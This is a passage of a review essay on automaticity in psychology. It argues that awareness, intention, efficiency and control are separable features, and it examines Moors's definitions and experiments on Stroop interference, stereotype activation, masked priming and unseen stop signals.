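# Automaticity as a bundle of separable features, and what it means for nonconscious goals in people and AI systems

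## What "automatic" means: four features

Psychologists loosely call a mental process automatic when it runs without awareness, intention, effort or control. Skilled typing is a common example. A process can have some of these four features without the others, so calling it "automatic" is vague unless the writer says which feature is meant. This vagueness causes the most problems in claims that people pursue goals without knowing it, and it also affects claims that AI systems have goals.

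Most people would call it automatic when an experienced driver changes from second gear to third while talking to a passenger. She may not notice doing it, and a minute later she may be unable to say which gear she was in. In one sense she clearly means to do it, since she set out to drive and changing gear is part of driving. It apparently takes little effort, as the conversation goes on. She could presumably stop it as well, leaving the gear lever alone and braking if a child ran into the road.

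Effort is the easiest of these to measure. Shinar, Meir and Ben-Shoham (1998) tested how well novice and experienced drivers detected and recalled signs while driving manual and automatic cars through a downtown area that required frequent gear changes. Novices detected signs less well in manual cars than in automatics, but experienced drivers showed no such difference. With practice, changing gear took so little attention that drivers had enough left for the signs. This result does not show whether they noticed the gear changes, intended them or could have stopped them. An action that takes little effort also need not be a fixed routine. In their 1996 conference paper *Automaticity and driving*, Groeger and Clegg analysed gear changes recorded on real roads. They found that changing up and changing down differed in variability, and that performance on specific components of the action did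 not predict performance on others. They concluded that the data gave little support to at least two theories of automaticity in driving.

### The four definitions

Unawareness means that the person is not conscious of some part of the process. That part needs to be specified, because it can be the stimulus that triggers the process, the goal it serves, the process itself or its influence on behaviour. In John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 experiments on bystanders, participants were less likely to help in an emergency when they believed that others were present. Asked afterwards, they all said that they had been aware of the other people but that this had not affected what they did. They were aware of the stimulus but, if their answers were sincere, not of its influence. By contrast, a beginner at the piano who checks each note as she plays it is aware of nearly every part of the process.

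A process is unintentional if it was not caused by a goal to engage in it. In a shadowing task, a listener repeats aloud the speech coming into one ear while other speech plays in the other. Neville Moray found in 1959 that listeners could not recall or recognise what was played to the ignored ear, yet some noticed their own name there, even though nobody had asked them to listen for it. Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin (1982), in *Automatic/Control Processing and Attention*, attributed this to a lifetime of practice in responding to one's name. Typing may take little thought, but it is intentional because it results from the typist's goal to type.

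Efficiency means that a process needs little attentional capacity, so it still works during a demanding second task. Schneider and colleagues give using a fork at dinner as a clear example of automatic processing, and remembering a telephone number long enough to dial it as an example of the opposite. A bystander's question can make someone forget the number but will hardly affect their use of the fork.

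A process is uncontrollable if it runs despite a goal to stop, change or prevent it. Unwanted thoughts can be like this. Daniel Wegner and Ralph Erber found in 1992 that a thought intruded more when people tried to suppress it while holding a number in mind. Using the fork lacks this feature, at least at the level of the whole action, because the diner can put it down when someone proposes a toast. Control also comes in degrees. People can hold their breath, for example, but only for a short time.

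These are working definitions, and later theorists have tightened them by spelling out intention and control in terms of a person's goals.

### How the features became a bundle

David Hartley distinguished automatic from voluntary motions of the body in 1749, and Joseph Jastrow extended the distinction to the mind in 1906. Jastrow thought that as practice fuses the steps of a performance into larger units, they require less and less consciousness, and that what drops out of awareness can also drop out of voluntary control. The experimental evidence came later, from two lines of research that long had little to do with each other.

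*Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977) reported a series of search experiments that became the standard reference for one line of research, on practised skill. Before each trial, participants saw one to four characters to look for. They then saw twenty displays in quick succession, each holding up to four characters, and had to say whether one of the targets had appeared. In the consistent conditions, a character that served as a target never served as a distractor on another trial, while in the varied conditions the same letters could be targets on some trials and distractors on others. Accuracy fell sharply in the varied conditions as the number of characters to compare increased, but the number hardly mattered in the consistent conditions. Every consistent condition was easier than the easiest varied one.

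They then traced how this ability develops. Four new participants searched for consonants from one half of the alphabet among consonants from the other half. Over 1,500 trials, the share of targets they detected rose from just over 50% to about 90%, and false alarms fell from about 12% to about 3%. The participants reported that they rehearsed the target letters with effort for roughly the first 600 trials, then gradually stopped being aware of doing so. After 2,100 trials, the experimenters swapped the two sets, so that the old distractors became the targets, and told the participants. Detection fell well below the level at which beginners had started. The participants needed about 2,100 trials to reach 90% again, compared with about 900 the first time.

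The trained search was clearly efficient. Participants also reported some unawareness of the process, and the search was quite resistant to control, since knowing that the targets and distractors had been swapped did not undo the training. (The old targets may still have drawn attention, or the participants may have learned to shut out the old distractors. Shiffrin and Schneider allowed for both.) But the search was intentional, because the participants had agreed to look for the letters. In a 1998 chapter on this history for the *Handbook of Social Psychology*, Wegner and Bargh point out that all this research took such consent for granted: drivers and typists start on purpose, and only then does the skill run by itself.

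The other line studied perception before awareness. It began with the "New Look", a mid-century movement in psychology which held that motives and expectations shape what people perceive. The movement's most disputed finding was perceptual defence, the claim that people have higher thresholds for perceiving emotionally threatening stimuli. This would require the mind to analyse a stimulus before the person consciously perceived it, an idea most psychologists at the time found unacceptable. Research on selective attention helped revive the idea. In 1960, Anne Treisman found that a narrative played to the ignored ear occasionally captured attention when its meaning fitted what the other ear was hearing, so people must have analysed some of its meaning without attending to it. Participants in such experiments did not have to intend this processing or know about it, so the evidence bore on both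 unintentionality and unawareness. The skill experiments could not show unintentionality.

In 1975 Michael Posner and Charles Snyder proposed criteria that joined the two: an automatic process occurs without intention, without producing conscious awareness and without interfering with other mental activity. In 1977 James Neely tested what happens when an automatic association and a deliberate expectation point to different responses. People could override an association they knew was wrong for the task, but only if they had enough time between the cue and the response, so whether the association counted as uncontrollable depended on the timing.

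These beginnings led to the all-or-none view, which holds that the four features always occur together or are absent together. Wegner and Bargh give a persuasive account of how it arose. Researchers in both traditions agreed that people are aware of conscious processes, intend them, and use attention to carry them out. They did not agree about automatic processes, because the two traditions had been studying different things, so theorists defined an automatic process as the opposite of a conscious one in every respect. That was a logical mistake. If conscious control requires several qualities at once, a process that lacks one of them is not consciously controlled, but it may still have the others.

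Researchers still held this view after the evidence for it had failed. *Attentional sensitization of unconscious visual processing*, a 2012 paper that argues against the view, describes researchers in fields from face recognition to emotion who accept an effect as "truly automatic" only if attention and task demands leave it unchanged. Attention and task demands often change such effects, so few processes qualify. Dual-process theories, which sort mental processes into two types, rely on a similar bundle of features. *The Mythical Number Two* (Melnikoff and Bargh, 2018) describes the usual two types as processes that are intentional, controllable, conscious and inefficient, and processes that are unintentional, uncontrollable, unconscious and efficient.

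John Bargh, a social psychologist then at New York University, had been separating the features of automaticity since the 1980s. *The four horsemen of automaticity* (Bargh, 1994) gave four of them a collective name and listed them in its subtitle: awareness, intention, efficiency and control. Four years later, Wegner and Bargh used the same four as their working definition and wrote that the properties of automatic processes "do not hang together in an all-or-none fashion". They cited earlier works for this point, including one from 1988 by Shiffrin, whose experiments had done much to establish the contrast between automatic and controlled processes.

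### Sixteen profiles

Call the list of features that a process has and lacks its feature profile. Four yes-or-no features allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 profiles. The all-or-none view permits two of them, the one with every feature and the one with none, and so rules out the other 14. On Wegner and Bargh's definition a process is automatic if it lacks at least one key quality of conscious control, which makes 15 of the 16 profiles automatic. A word that fits 15 cases out of 16 tells a reader very little. (Their chapter is not quite consistent here. A page before that definition they write that automatic processes are in all cases efficient, and if that were so, only eight profiles would be left.)

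The practical difference lies in what one experiment can establish. The table sets out what the cases above support.

| Process | Unaware? | Unintentional? | Efficient? | Uncontrollable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced driver's gear change | Not measured | No, as part of driving | Yes | Not measured |
| Trained letter search | Of the process, by self-report | No | Yes | Largely: very slow to reverse |
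| Catching one's own name in the ignored ear | No, the listener hears it | Yes | Probably | Not measured |
| Effect of other bystanders on helping | Of the influence, by self-report | Probably | Not measured | Not measured |

On the decompositional view, no feature implies another and each needs its own test, so a gap in a row stays empty until that feature is tested. Someone who holds the all-or-none view may instead fill every gap in the row from a single "yes". For the gear change, the drivers' good sign detection shows efficiency, which on the all-or-none view would wrongly imply that they did not mean to change gear. For the bystanders, the view would imply that people cannot resist the influence of a crowd. Darley and Latané, however, ended their article with the hope that people who understood the forces that make them hesitate might be better able to overcome them.

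A defender of the bundle could reply that the mixed rows describe tasks that combine several processes. Schneider and colleagues wrote in 1982 that it would be hard to find any task that people accomplish without both automatic and controlled processes. A gear change might then consist of a purely controlled decision and a purely automatic movement, so that the task has a mixed profile but neither process does. This is a fair objection to the table, whose rows are mostly whole tasks. Answering it would require isolating a single component in the laboratory and showing that it has some of the features but lacks others.

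Nonconscious goal pursuit, in which a goal guides behaviour although the person is unaware that it has become active or is operating, needs the same care. A goal here is a representation of a desired state that can cause behaviour directed at that state. Psychologists have tried to produce the phenomenon by goal priming, in which people briefly encounter words or cues related to a goal, usually in a task presented as unrelated. *Conscious thought does not guide moment-to-moment actions*, a 2013 review, confidently claims that mere exposure to words about achievement can set off efforts to master later tasks, and that participants are typically unaware of this influence on their behaviour. It concludes that people both start and regulate such behaviour with no awareness of the process. This conclusion goes well beyond unawareness of the influence, since a participant may know that she read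 the words and that she is trying hard, and be unaware only that the words affected her effort. The priming procedure is also meant to show that the pursuit is unintentional, because she never decided to take up the goal. Her unawareness of the words' influence doesn't show whether the pursuit, once begun, would survive a demanding second task or continue if she wanted to stop.

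## Conceptual analysis: defining each feature without the others

Researchers can meaningfully test the four features separately only if they define each one without reference to the others. A researcher who defines control as conscious control will never find a controlled process that runs without awareness, because her definition excludes it. She could report a perfect correlation between control and awareness, but it would follow from her definition and would not be evidence of how the two are related.

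The usual wording in the field invites this mistake. Bargh and Chartrand, for example, start from evidence that people's capacity for "conscious, intentional control" is quite limited, and infer that most of moment-to-moment mental life must run by nonconscious means. As worded, that doesn't follow, for the same reason that the all-or-none view doesn't: a process can be unintentional while the person is fully aware of it, as she is of a tune that keeps coming into her head. (Their evidence may support the conclusion in some other way.)

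In 2006, psychologists Agnes Moors and Jan De Houwer published a conceptual analysis of eight features of automaticity, including speed and several kinds of dependence on goals. In *Automaticity*, Moors (2016) returned to the main definitions and added a theory of how the features relate. She breaks each feature down into its components, defining control in terms of goals, efficiency in terms of the amount of attention, and speed in terms of time. None of these three definitions includes consciousness.

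### Control and intention

On this definition, a person controls a process when she has a goal about it, the state she desires comes about, and the goal causes that state. Moors counts the process as uncontrolled if any of the three is absent. A woman who wants her hiccups to stop has controlled them if she holds her breath and they stop because of it. If she holds her breath and they continue, the desired state is missing. If they end by themselves at the moment she wishes them gone, the causal link is missing. If she doesn't mind having hiccups, she has no goal about them.

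"Uncontrolled" is therefore a weaker claim than "uncontrollable". Only the woman who tries and fails to stop her hiccups has evidence that they are uncontrollable. An experiment that doesn't ask participants to resist an effect can show at most that they did not control it.

Goals about a process can be promoting goals, which are to engage in it, or counteracting goals, which are to prevent, change or interrupt it. A process controlled in the promoting sense is also called "intentional". A process can be controlled in one sense without being controlled in the other. A yawn in a meeting usually starts without any goal to yawn, yet the person may manage to stifle it. Conversely, people swallow a pill on purpose but cannot stop the swallow halfway through.

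The three ingredients of control (a goal, the desired state coming about, and the goal causing it) may not be quite enough. Suppose a waiter wants to be rid of a heavy tray, and the wish alarms him so much that his hands shake and he drops it. His goal caused the desired state, but few people would say that he controlled the fall of the tray. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and a full definition of control would have to say what kind of causing counts. The problem hardly arises in the laboratory, where the goal is usually an instruction and the response is a key press.

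### Goal-directed but unintentional acts

The definition also distinguishes goal-directed action from intentional action, which ordinary speech treats as the same. A hungry man reading at a table wants an apple, and he takes one from a bowl while he keeps reading. His reach is goal-directed because it serves his goal of having an apple. It is also intentional if he formed a further goal, to reach, and that goal caused the movement. If his desire for an apple and the sight of the bowl triggered a practised movement without any goal to reach, the reach was goal-directed but unintentional.

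Many people would resist this description, and the man himself might say that he meant to get the apple. He did, but a goal to reach may or may not have helped cause the movement. Similarly, an experienced driver who changes gear while talking intends to drive, but she intends the gear change only if a goal to change gear causes it.

Researchers seldom allow for such cases. According to Anderson (2018), most experiments on attention and cognitive control assume a link between voluntary processes and goal-directed behaviour. An experimenter who relies on that link will conclude that participants intended any behaviour that serves their goals.

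Goal priming raises the opposite possibility. If words about achievement activate a goal to work hard, and that goal makes a participant work hard, all three ingredients of control are present. Her effort is intentional on Moors's definition even if she does not know she has the goal, because the definition does not mention awareness. But the activation of the goal was unintentional, because it was not caused by a goal to adopt it. So anyone who calls nonconscious goal pursuit unintentional should say whether they mean how the person acquired the goal or what she did because of it.

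This assumes that the words activated a goal. Moors distinguishes goals from expectations and from mere representations, which stand for things the person neither desires nor expects. The word "achieve" might activate only the idea of achievement, without making the participant want it.

### Awareness of what, and how much attention

Moors treats a process as a transition from an input to an output. Being conscious of a process means being conscious of the input, the output and the transition between them, so a process counts as unconscious if the person is unaware of even one of them. Someone who hears "What is the capital of France?" and thinks "Paris" is conscious of the question and the answer, but she could not say how one led to the other, so her retrieval of the name is unconscious.

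By this definition, a process is conscious only if all three elements are conscious. Each element can be conscious or not, which gives eight combinations, and seven of them count as unconscious. Those seven would include most remembering and a good deal of deliberate reasoning. "Unconscious" is then nearly as vague as "automatic" unless the writer specifies which element is not conscious.

Moors's scheme can accommodate influence on behaviour, although it is not one of her three elements. Processes can be described at different levels, and a large one can be divided into smaller ones, each with its own input and output. If seeing the other people is the input and failing to help is the output, Darley and Latané's bystanders were unaware of the transition between them. A separate name for influence is still useful because experimenters usually ask about it directly.

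Efficiency concerns only the amount of attention a process needs, but attention also has a direction, which is partly independent of the amount. A reader has to look at a word to read it, but once she is looking, reading takes very little capacity. So a process that fails when attention is directed elsewhere may still be efficient. To show that it is inefficient, an experimenter would have to keep attention on the stimulus and use up capacity with a second task.

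Speed often appears on lists of the features of automaticity, and researchers easily confuse how long a process takes with how long its stimulus lasts. A glimpse of a face can start a slow train of thought, while a sign in view all day can trigger a response in a fraction of a second. Speed and efficiency come in degrees, and so does control, since a person can partly achieve a goal. Researchers dispute whether consciousness comes in degrees, with some experiments suggesting a gradual transition from unconscious to conscious processing and others a sudden one.

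### What a single counterexample can settle

Defining the features separately allows for one to occur without another, but they might still always occur together. Defenders of the all-or-none view have claimed, for instance, that attention is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. If it were, neither would ever occur without the other, even with separate definitions.

A is necessary for B if B never occurs without A. Proving this would require examining every case in which A is absent. Nobody can do that, so researchers collect some cases in which A and B are both absent and generalise to the rest. One case of B without A refutes the claim. A is sufficient for B if B always occurs when A does. No finite set of cases proves this, and one case of A without B refutes it. For the all-or-none view to be correct, both claims must hold for every pair of features. Some good counterexamples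 are enough to support the decompositional view.

Moors goes through the pairs formed by goals, attention and consciousness. The table gives her conclusions.

| Claim | What would refute it | Moors's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Attention requires a current goal | Attention drawn by something the person has no current goal about | Refuted: what people selected or were rewarded for in the past can direct attention |
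| A goal is enough for attention | A goal that fails to direct attention | True of searching; false of attending to a particular stimulus, which must also be there |
| Consciousness requires attention | Awareness of something unattended | Not true of every type of consciousness, though researchers dispute the cases |
| Attention is enough for consciousness | An attended stimulus that stays unconscious | Refuted in some cases, where other conditions are also needed |
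| Control requires consciousness | A goal that guides or stops a process although the person is unaware of the goal or of the stimulus | Refuted, at least under certain conditions |

A counterexample is harder to establish than the logic suggests, because the experimenter has to show that something was absent. Some researchers report that people notice the gist of a scene they are not attending to, but critics answer that a little attention reached the scene anyway. The evidence on the other side has a similar weakness. People often fail to report an unexpected object in plain view when they are attending to something else, which suggests that they were not conscious of it. But they might have seen it and immediately forgotten it. The philosopher Jesse Prinz replied that people in such studies say they saw nothing, whereas people who forget usually say they saw something and cannot recall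 what. His reply is plausible, but like the original result, it rests on self-report.

### Features as conditions, and the two thresholds

Moors, following an argument that Bargh made in 1992, treats each feature as a condition under which a process can run, not as a fixed property of the process. An efficient process can run when attention is scarce, a fast one when time is short, and an unconscious one when the person is not conscious of its input, its output or the transition between them. The same process might run with little attention in one setting and need a lot in another.

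If features are conditions, the traditional list can be extended, since a process also depends on how bright a stimulus is or how often the person has met it before. Moors combines these conditions in a theory of representational quality. Many processes work on a mental representation of a stimulus, and the quality of that representation must be high enough. Quality depends on how strongly and for how long the representation is active, and perhaps on how distinct it is from others. An intense or long-lasting stimulus raises the quality, as do attention, repetition, and goals or expectations that have already activated the representation. These effects add up, so more of one can make up for less of another.

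If the total passes a lower threshold, the representation can be processed unconsciously, and if it passes a higher one, processing becomes conscious. Suppose the lower threshold is 4, the higher is 8, and a faint, brief word contributes 2. If a person pays the word little attention, adding 1, the total is 3 and the word has no effect. If she attends closely, adding 3 instead, the total is 5 and the word can affect her without her seeing it. If she also saw the word a minute ago, adding another 4, the total is 9 and she sees it.

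Consciousness therefore differs from attention, goals and time, which all help determine the total. It is mainly a result of the total, though Moors allows that it can affect quality later. No single condition determines whether the person becomes conscious of the stimulus. A long, clear stimulus may become conscious with little attention, while a brief one may stay unconscious despite close attention if a second image, called a mask, immediately follows and hides it.

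The theory also makes comparisons between processes harder. If judging faces takes less attention than judging words in some experiment, judging faces may be more efficient, or the faces may have been larger and brighter, making up for the missing attention. Moors concludes that researchers should hold every other condition equal or map all the conditions each process needs. She uses the same point against defenders of the all-or-none view who defend generalising from the cases studied so far as an inference to the best explanation. If attention proved necessary for consciousness only in experiments with faint and unfamiliar stimuli, it might not be necessary when the stimulus is strong or familiar.

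The evidence for compensation is fairly good. In masking experiments, a brighter stimulus can make up for a shorter exposure, and diverting attention impairs the processing of repeated words less than that of new ones. The main weakness is that researchers infer representational quality from brain activity in areas that code for the stimulus, or from how well people perform. Moors leaves finding better measures to future work. Until someone can measure quality independently, a defender of the theory can explain almost any awkward result by supposing that some unmeasured condition was high or low. In some experiments, the effect of a hidden stimulus and its visibility also do not change together, so quality may be only one of several requirements for consciousness. It is also unclear how far compensation goes. On the radical version, no condition is necessary because others can always replace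 it, while on the weaker version each can drop only so far.

### Logan and Bargh on a single criterion

Some theorists have tried to keep "automatic" as a single term by finding a less demanding criterion than the full list. They had good reason to, because even standard examples fail the full list. In the Simon effect, people respond more slowly when a stimulus appears in a position that conflicts with the required response, even though position is irrelevant to the task. Yamaguchi notes that evidence has accumulated that such interference, long attributed to automatic processing, does not come from purely automatic processing that satisfies every property on the list.

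The psychologist Gordon Logan held that automaticity comes in degrees and increases with practice. This fits the way skills develop. Shiffrin and Schneider's trainees improved over many hundreds of trials, with no obvious point at which their search became automatic. In *On the automaticity of language processing*, Hartsuiker and Moors also treat automaticity as a matter of degree, but they describe it as a set of interrelated features. Before applying this view to language, they divide language use into parts, such as monologue and dialogue. Moors accepts that researchers can at best call one process more automatic than another.

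A gradual view has no cut-off, though, and nearly every process will be automatic to some extent. The features also still need to be tested separately. With practice, a typist may need less and less attention while remaining just as able to stop, in which case her typing has become more automatic in terms of efficiency but not control.

In 1988 Logan also proposed an explanation of what practice does. A child who adds 6 and 7 at first counts up step by step. Enough repetition links the problem directly to its answer, so she retrieves 13 from memory in one step. Logan defined automatic processing as this kind of direct retrieval, which gives a clear criterion and makes the list of features unnecessary.

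Logan defines "automatic" as "retrieved from memory". Moors objects that he turned an explanation into a definition before anyone had tested it sufficiently. Chemists could define water as H₂O because they already had abundant evidence that the clear liquid in rivers and rain was H₂O. Logan's definition is also circular. Under it, the claim that practice makes a child's addition automatic because retrieval replaces counting means only that practice makes her retrieve answers because she comes to retrieve them. The definition also makes it impossible for any experiment to find an automatic process that works in some other way.

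There is a rival explanation that the definition would rule out unfairly. John R. Anderson proposed in 1992 that practice can also strengthen a procedure, which a person can then apply to new material. Someone who has practised a method of mental multiplication might use it quickly and with little effort on numbers she has never multiplied before. On Logan's definition this would not be automatic, however little attention it took. (Retrieval and rule-following are also notoriously hard to tell apart in experiments, since both can explain how people handle new cases.)

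Bargh chose a different minimum, autonomy. A process is autonomous if, once started, it runs to its end without needing conscious guidance or monitoring. This covers both a reflex and a practised gear change, whether or not the person meant to start them. Most of what people ordinarily call automatic is autonomous in this sense, which makes autonomy the most natural single criterion. But the definition refers to conscious guidance, so it defines autonomy partly through another feature, whether the process is conscious. It also doesn't specify whether the person can stop the process, as a typist can by lifting her fingers from the keys, even if they need no monitoring.

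Bargh then sorted automatic processes into three classes by what they need in order to start. Preconscious processes, such as automatically evaluating things as good or bad and activating stereotypes, need only the presence of the triggering stimulus. Postconscious processes also need some recent conscious thought, whose effects carry over into what the person does next. Goal-dependent processes, such as typing, need a goal. The classification has held up better than the criterion because it sorts processes by their conditions, which fits the idea that features are conditions. Under this classification, goal priming can involve more than one class. If a participant consciously reads words about achievement and the words activate a goal, the activation is postconscious, and any extra effort the goal then produces is goal-dependent.

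### Does true control require consciousness?

The definitions above allow a person to control a process without being conscious of doing so. Some philosophers and psychologists disagree because they think consciousness is part of "true" control. On their view, a goal that works without a person's awareness may produce orderly behaviour but does not give her control over it.

Moors replies that this definition is not necessary, since a goal, a desired state and a causal link between them are enough to define control. This is unlikely to persuade her opponents, who can say that she has defined something other than control.

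Part of the disagreement is about what "control" means. If psychologists reserve the word for conscious control, they need another name for cases where a goal starts or stops a process without the person's awareness. Whichever definition they use, they still need experiments to find out whether this ever happens.

The opponents do have a point, because Moors's definition requires that the person has the goal, and a representation she cannot report or reconsider may not be hers in the sense that matters for praise and blame. Deciding this would take an account of what makes a goal someone's own, and awareness might be part of that account. But defining control to include consciousness assumes that it is, without argument.

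The claim is easier to test as a factual one, that control never occurs without consciousness, however "control" is defined. Moors cites experiments in which a stop signal, shown too briefly for people to see, made them stop or slow down. If these results are sound, people do not need to be conscious of the signal when it takes effect. But the participants had a rule about what the signal meant, and some researchers hold that people can apply a rule to an unseen stimulus only if they set up the rule in advance. Consciousness might then be necessary when a person adopts a goal, even if it is not needed when the goal takes effect.

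## Laboratory experiments in which the features come apart

The experiments with unseen stop signals are evidence of control without awareness only if the participants did not see the signals. Experimenters cannot observe any of the four features directly. They infer unawareness from a detection test, unintentionality from the instructions they gave, efficiency by adding a second task, and uncontrollability by asking people to resist. Each measure can fail, so several well-known dissociations are less secure than they first appear.

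### Reading and stereotyping without intending to

In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word is printed in and try to ignore the word. They take longer to say "green" when the word is RED than when it is GREEN. They read the word even though they are trying to ignore it, so the reading seems both unintentional and hard to control.

Kahneman and Chajczyk (1983), in *Tests of the automaticity of reading*, asked whether involuntary reading is also efficient. They showed a colour word beside a coloured bar and sometimes added a neutral word, unrelated to colour. In their first experiment, the difference in response time between conflicting and matching colour words fell from 121 to 65 milliseconds when the neutral word was present. They supposed that people read only one word at a time, so that on about half the trials the neutral word captured attention and the colour word went unread.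 They concluded that involuntary reading fails one of the standard criteria of automaticity.

The result is weaker evidence about efficiency than it seems, because the neutral word may have changed where people attended without using much capacity. Cho, Lien and Proctor (2006) separated the direction of attention from the use of capacity in *Stroop Dilution Depends on the Nature of the Color Carrier*. In their first experiment, 16 students named the colour in which the colour word was shown, so they had to attend to that word. The Stroop effect was 106 ms whether or not a neutral word appeared above or below it. The effect shrank when the neutral word carried the colour instead. Reading the colour word therefore depended on where people directed their attention, but these experiments don't show how much attention it needs.

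The Stroop effect may also mix two processes. In 2003, Mitterer, La Heij and Van der Heijden proposed that a colour word always activates its name automatically, and that it delays the response further when it captures attention. When they showed a location cue just before the display, the effect was 49 ms without a neutral word and 43 ms with one, so about that much seemed to be independent of attention. But in 2005, Roberts and Besner nearly eliminated the effect by having people respond to the colour of a neutral word at the centre of the screen. A colour word nearby then made a difference of only 4 ms, which was not significant. Their participants pressed keys, which conflict less with colour words than spoken answers do, so the result does not quite refute the two-part account, though it makes it harder to believe that the automatic part occurs on every trial.

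How attention is spread across a word's letters can affect how much the word's meaning interferes with naming its colour. In *Automaticity revisited* (2015), Labuschagne and Besner had students name the colour of neutral words, such as "keg", and of words associated with a different colour, such as "sky" printed in green. When all the letters were marked and printed in one colour, the 40 students in the analysis took 22 ms longer to respond to the associated words than to the neutral ones. When a single letter was marked and coloured differently from the rest, the difference was 1 ms.

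Augustinova and Ferrand object to this kind of inference because interference can shrink when two responses no longer compete, even though the reader still takes in the word's meaning. The objection has less force here, because "sky" was never a possible answer. Labuschagne and Besner also looked for another trace of meaning, a delay in naming a colour associated with the word on the previous trial, and found it only when all the letters were marked. But other researchers had failed to remove the interference by marking one letter, perhaps because their words had no gaps between letters. Readers may be unable to stop themselves reading a word they attend to as a whole, but an experimenter can apparently stop them by narrowing their attention.

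A memory load tests efficiency more directly. In 1991 Daniel Gilbert and Gregory Hixon showed participants a video in which either an Asian or a white woman held up cards with incomplete words, such as "S_Y" and "POLI_E". Participants formed more words from the stereotype of Asians ("shy", "polite") when the woman was Asian. Participants holding an eight-digit number in mind showed no such difference, although they had noticed her ethnicity. Nobody had asked participants to think about stereotypes, so the activation of the stereotype was apparently unintentional but not efficient.

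The second experiment shows that the timing of the load matters. When participants had time to activate the stereotype before they became busy, the load made their judgements of the woman more stereotyped. A second task interferes with whatever mental process is running at the time, including any effort to correct a first impression. So an effect may grow under load because the load has disabled something that normally restrains it.

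In Patricia Devine's influential 1989 model, stereotypes are activated automatically and inevitably, and people can control only whether they apply them. Gilbert and Hixon's first experiment is hard to reconcile with the claim that activation is inevitable. Moskowitz, Gollwitzer and colleagues (1999) went further and proposed that people with long-standing egalitarian goals keep stereotypes from becoming active at all, without effort or a conscious decision. If so, these people control activation in the sense of counteracting it, although they do so efficiently and without awareness.

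In all these cases, the evidence that the process is unintentional is that nobody told participants to carry it out. But participants may have goals other than the one the experimenter gave them. Moors describes an experiment by Vogt and colleagues in which participants had to respond to the words "ship" and "field" on some trials. The same words drew their attention on other trials, where they were irrelevant. In the Stroop task, the goal of naming colours may extend to words that name colours. Interference of this kind can disappear when researchers remove the overlap between the task and the irrelevant feature, according to *Attentional sensitization of unconscious visual processing*.

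Kleinsorge (2021), in *Stimulus-Response Conflict Tasks and Their Use in Clinical Psychology*, gives the example of people in a laboratory who have to press the left key when they see a right-pointing arrow. The arrow briefly activates the wrong response. Outside the laboratory, nobody who sees a right-pointing arrow feels an urge to press something on their right. The wrong response is unintentional, yet it occurs only because the person has adopted a goal of pressing keys in response to arrows.

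### Unseen primes that depend on attention

Masked priming comes closer than the Stroop task to isolating a single process. The experimenter flashes a word or number, called the prime, for a few hundredths of a second, then covers it with a mask, usually random letters. A visible target follows. If people respond faster when the prime is related to the target, they must have processed the prime. They cannot have used it in a deliberate strategy if they did not know it was there, so anyone who thinks the features of automaticity occur together should expect that the effect does not depend on attention either.

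In three experiments in which participants compared numbers, Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002), in *Unconscious Masked Priming Depends on Temporal Attention*, found that unseen primes affected responses only when participants were attending at the moment the prime and target appeared. When participants attended to another moment, the priming vanished, even if the prime and target were the same number. *The time course of temporal attention effects on non-conscious prime processing* reports a compatible result: a tone that directed attention to the time of the target increased priming, regardless of how visible the prime was.

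These experiments varied when people attended. Martens and Kiefer (2009), in *Specifying attentional top-down influences on subsequent unconscious semantic processing*, tried to vary how much attention was available. On each trial, their 31 participants first did either an easy or a hard task. The easy task was to check whether a word contained a capital letter, and the hard one was to judge whether its first or last letter had a closed shape, as "B" does. A masked prime then appeared for 33 ms, and participants decided whether a target was a real word. Related primes, such as "hen" before "egg", sped up the decision by 40 ms after the easy task and by 13.5 ms after the hard task, but the latter effect was not significant.

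This looks like a process that occurs without awareness but is not efficient. However, participants had finished the first task before the prime appeared, so this interpretation assumes that a hard task leaves people short of capacity for some time afterwards. The hard task also directed them to the shapes of letters, while the easy one made them scan the whole word. Martens and Kiefer recognised this and ran a second experiment with two tasks that a pilot study had found about equally hard. In one, people judged the shapes of letters, and in the other they judged whether a word named something living. Half a second later, primes produced 44 ms of priming after the judgement about meaning and none after the judgement about shape.

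At a delay of 200 ms, response times showed the opposite pattern, with 38 ms of priming after the shape task and a non-significant 12 ms after the meaning task. Martens and Kiefer blamed the small number of trials, citing a later study with twice as many trials that gave the result they had expected. The error rates in their own experiment also fitted that result better. The two experiments together are fairly good evidence that unseen words affect people only when the current task prepares them for it. They are weaker evidence about efficiency, since the difference in the first experiment might have come partly or wholly from the kind of task.

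Other researchers have found the same dependence on what people are doing. In 2012, Adriaan Spruyt and colleagues had participants read target words aloud after masked primes that were pleasant or unpleasant. Participants read a target faster when the prime matched it in pleasantness, but only if the rest of the experiment encouraged them to attend to pleasantness. In other experiments, a hidden shape affected responses when people judged the target's shape but not when they judged its colour. Wilfried Kunde and colleagues found that when people judged the visible numbers 1 and 4, the hidden numbers 2 and 3 affected their judgements because 2 and 3 lay within the range they expected. Hidden numbers outside that range had no effect.

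Unaware processing may not always need attention. According to *The Role of Spatial Attention in Nonconscious Processing*, how much it needs varies with the type of information, and unseen faces appear to need less than other stimuli. These findings still don't support the all-or-none view of automaticity.

### Unseen signals that start or stop a task

In the experiments described so far, the unseen stimulus changed how fast people did a task they had already chosen. In 2007 Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham tested whether it could affect the choice of task. A visible figure signaled whether participants should judge the sound or the meaning of the next word. A masked figure appeared just before it, and when the masked figure stood for the other task, participants performed worse. Brain scans showed more activity in areas serving the wrong task, which suggests that participants had begun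 to prepare it and were not merely confused. The effect was stronger when the masked figure was harder to see, so occasional glimpses of it are unlikely to explain the result.

Simon van Gaal and colleagues did the same for stopping. In their 2008 experiment, people responded on most trials but held back when they saw a particular signal. When a mask hid the signal, people still responded more slowly, and electrical activity over the front of the brain resembled the activity seen when people deliberately hold back. In a 2009 experiment, the signal came after people had begun to prepare a response. Hidden stop signals slowed their responses and occasionally prevented them.

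These experiments are the clearest cases of control without awareness of the stimulus, but the participants already knew the rule. Yu-Chin Chiu and Adam Aron reported in 2014 that unseen signals trigger inhibition only if people are already prepared to inhibit their responses.

In 2012, François Ric and Dominique Muller showed people two digits and a masked word, either "add" or a control word, and then asked them whether a symbol was a number. After the hidden "add", people were faster to recognise a number that was the sum of the two digits. They had never agreed to add anything, so the unseen word seems to have started the addition. A second experiment found the effect even when the digits were hidden too. If the finding is sound, it counts against the suggestion that people must consciously set up a rule before an unseen stimulus can trigger it. But people are very well practised at adding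 small numbers, so the result may not extend to goals they haven't yet learned how to pursue. The finding also depends on a small difference in response times and on a test showing that people could not see the instruction.

### How awareness tests fail

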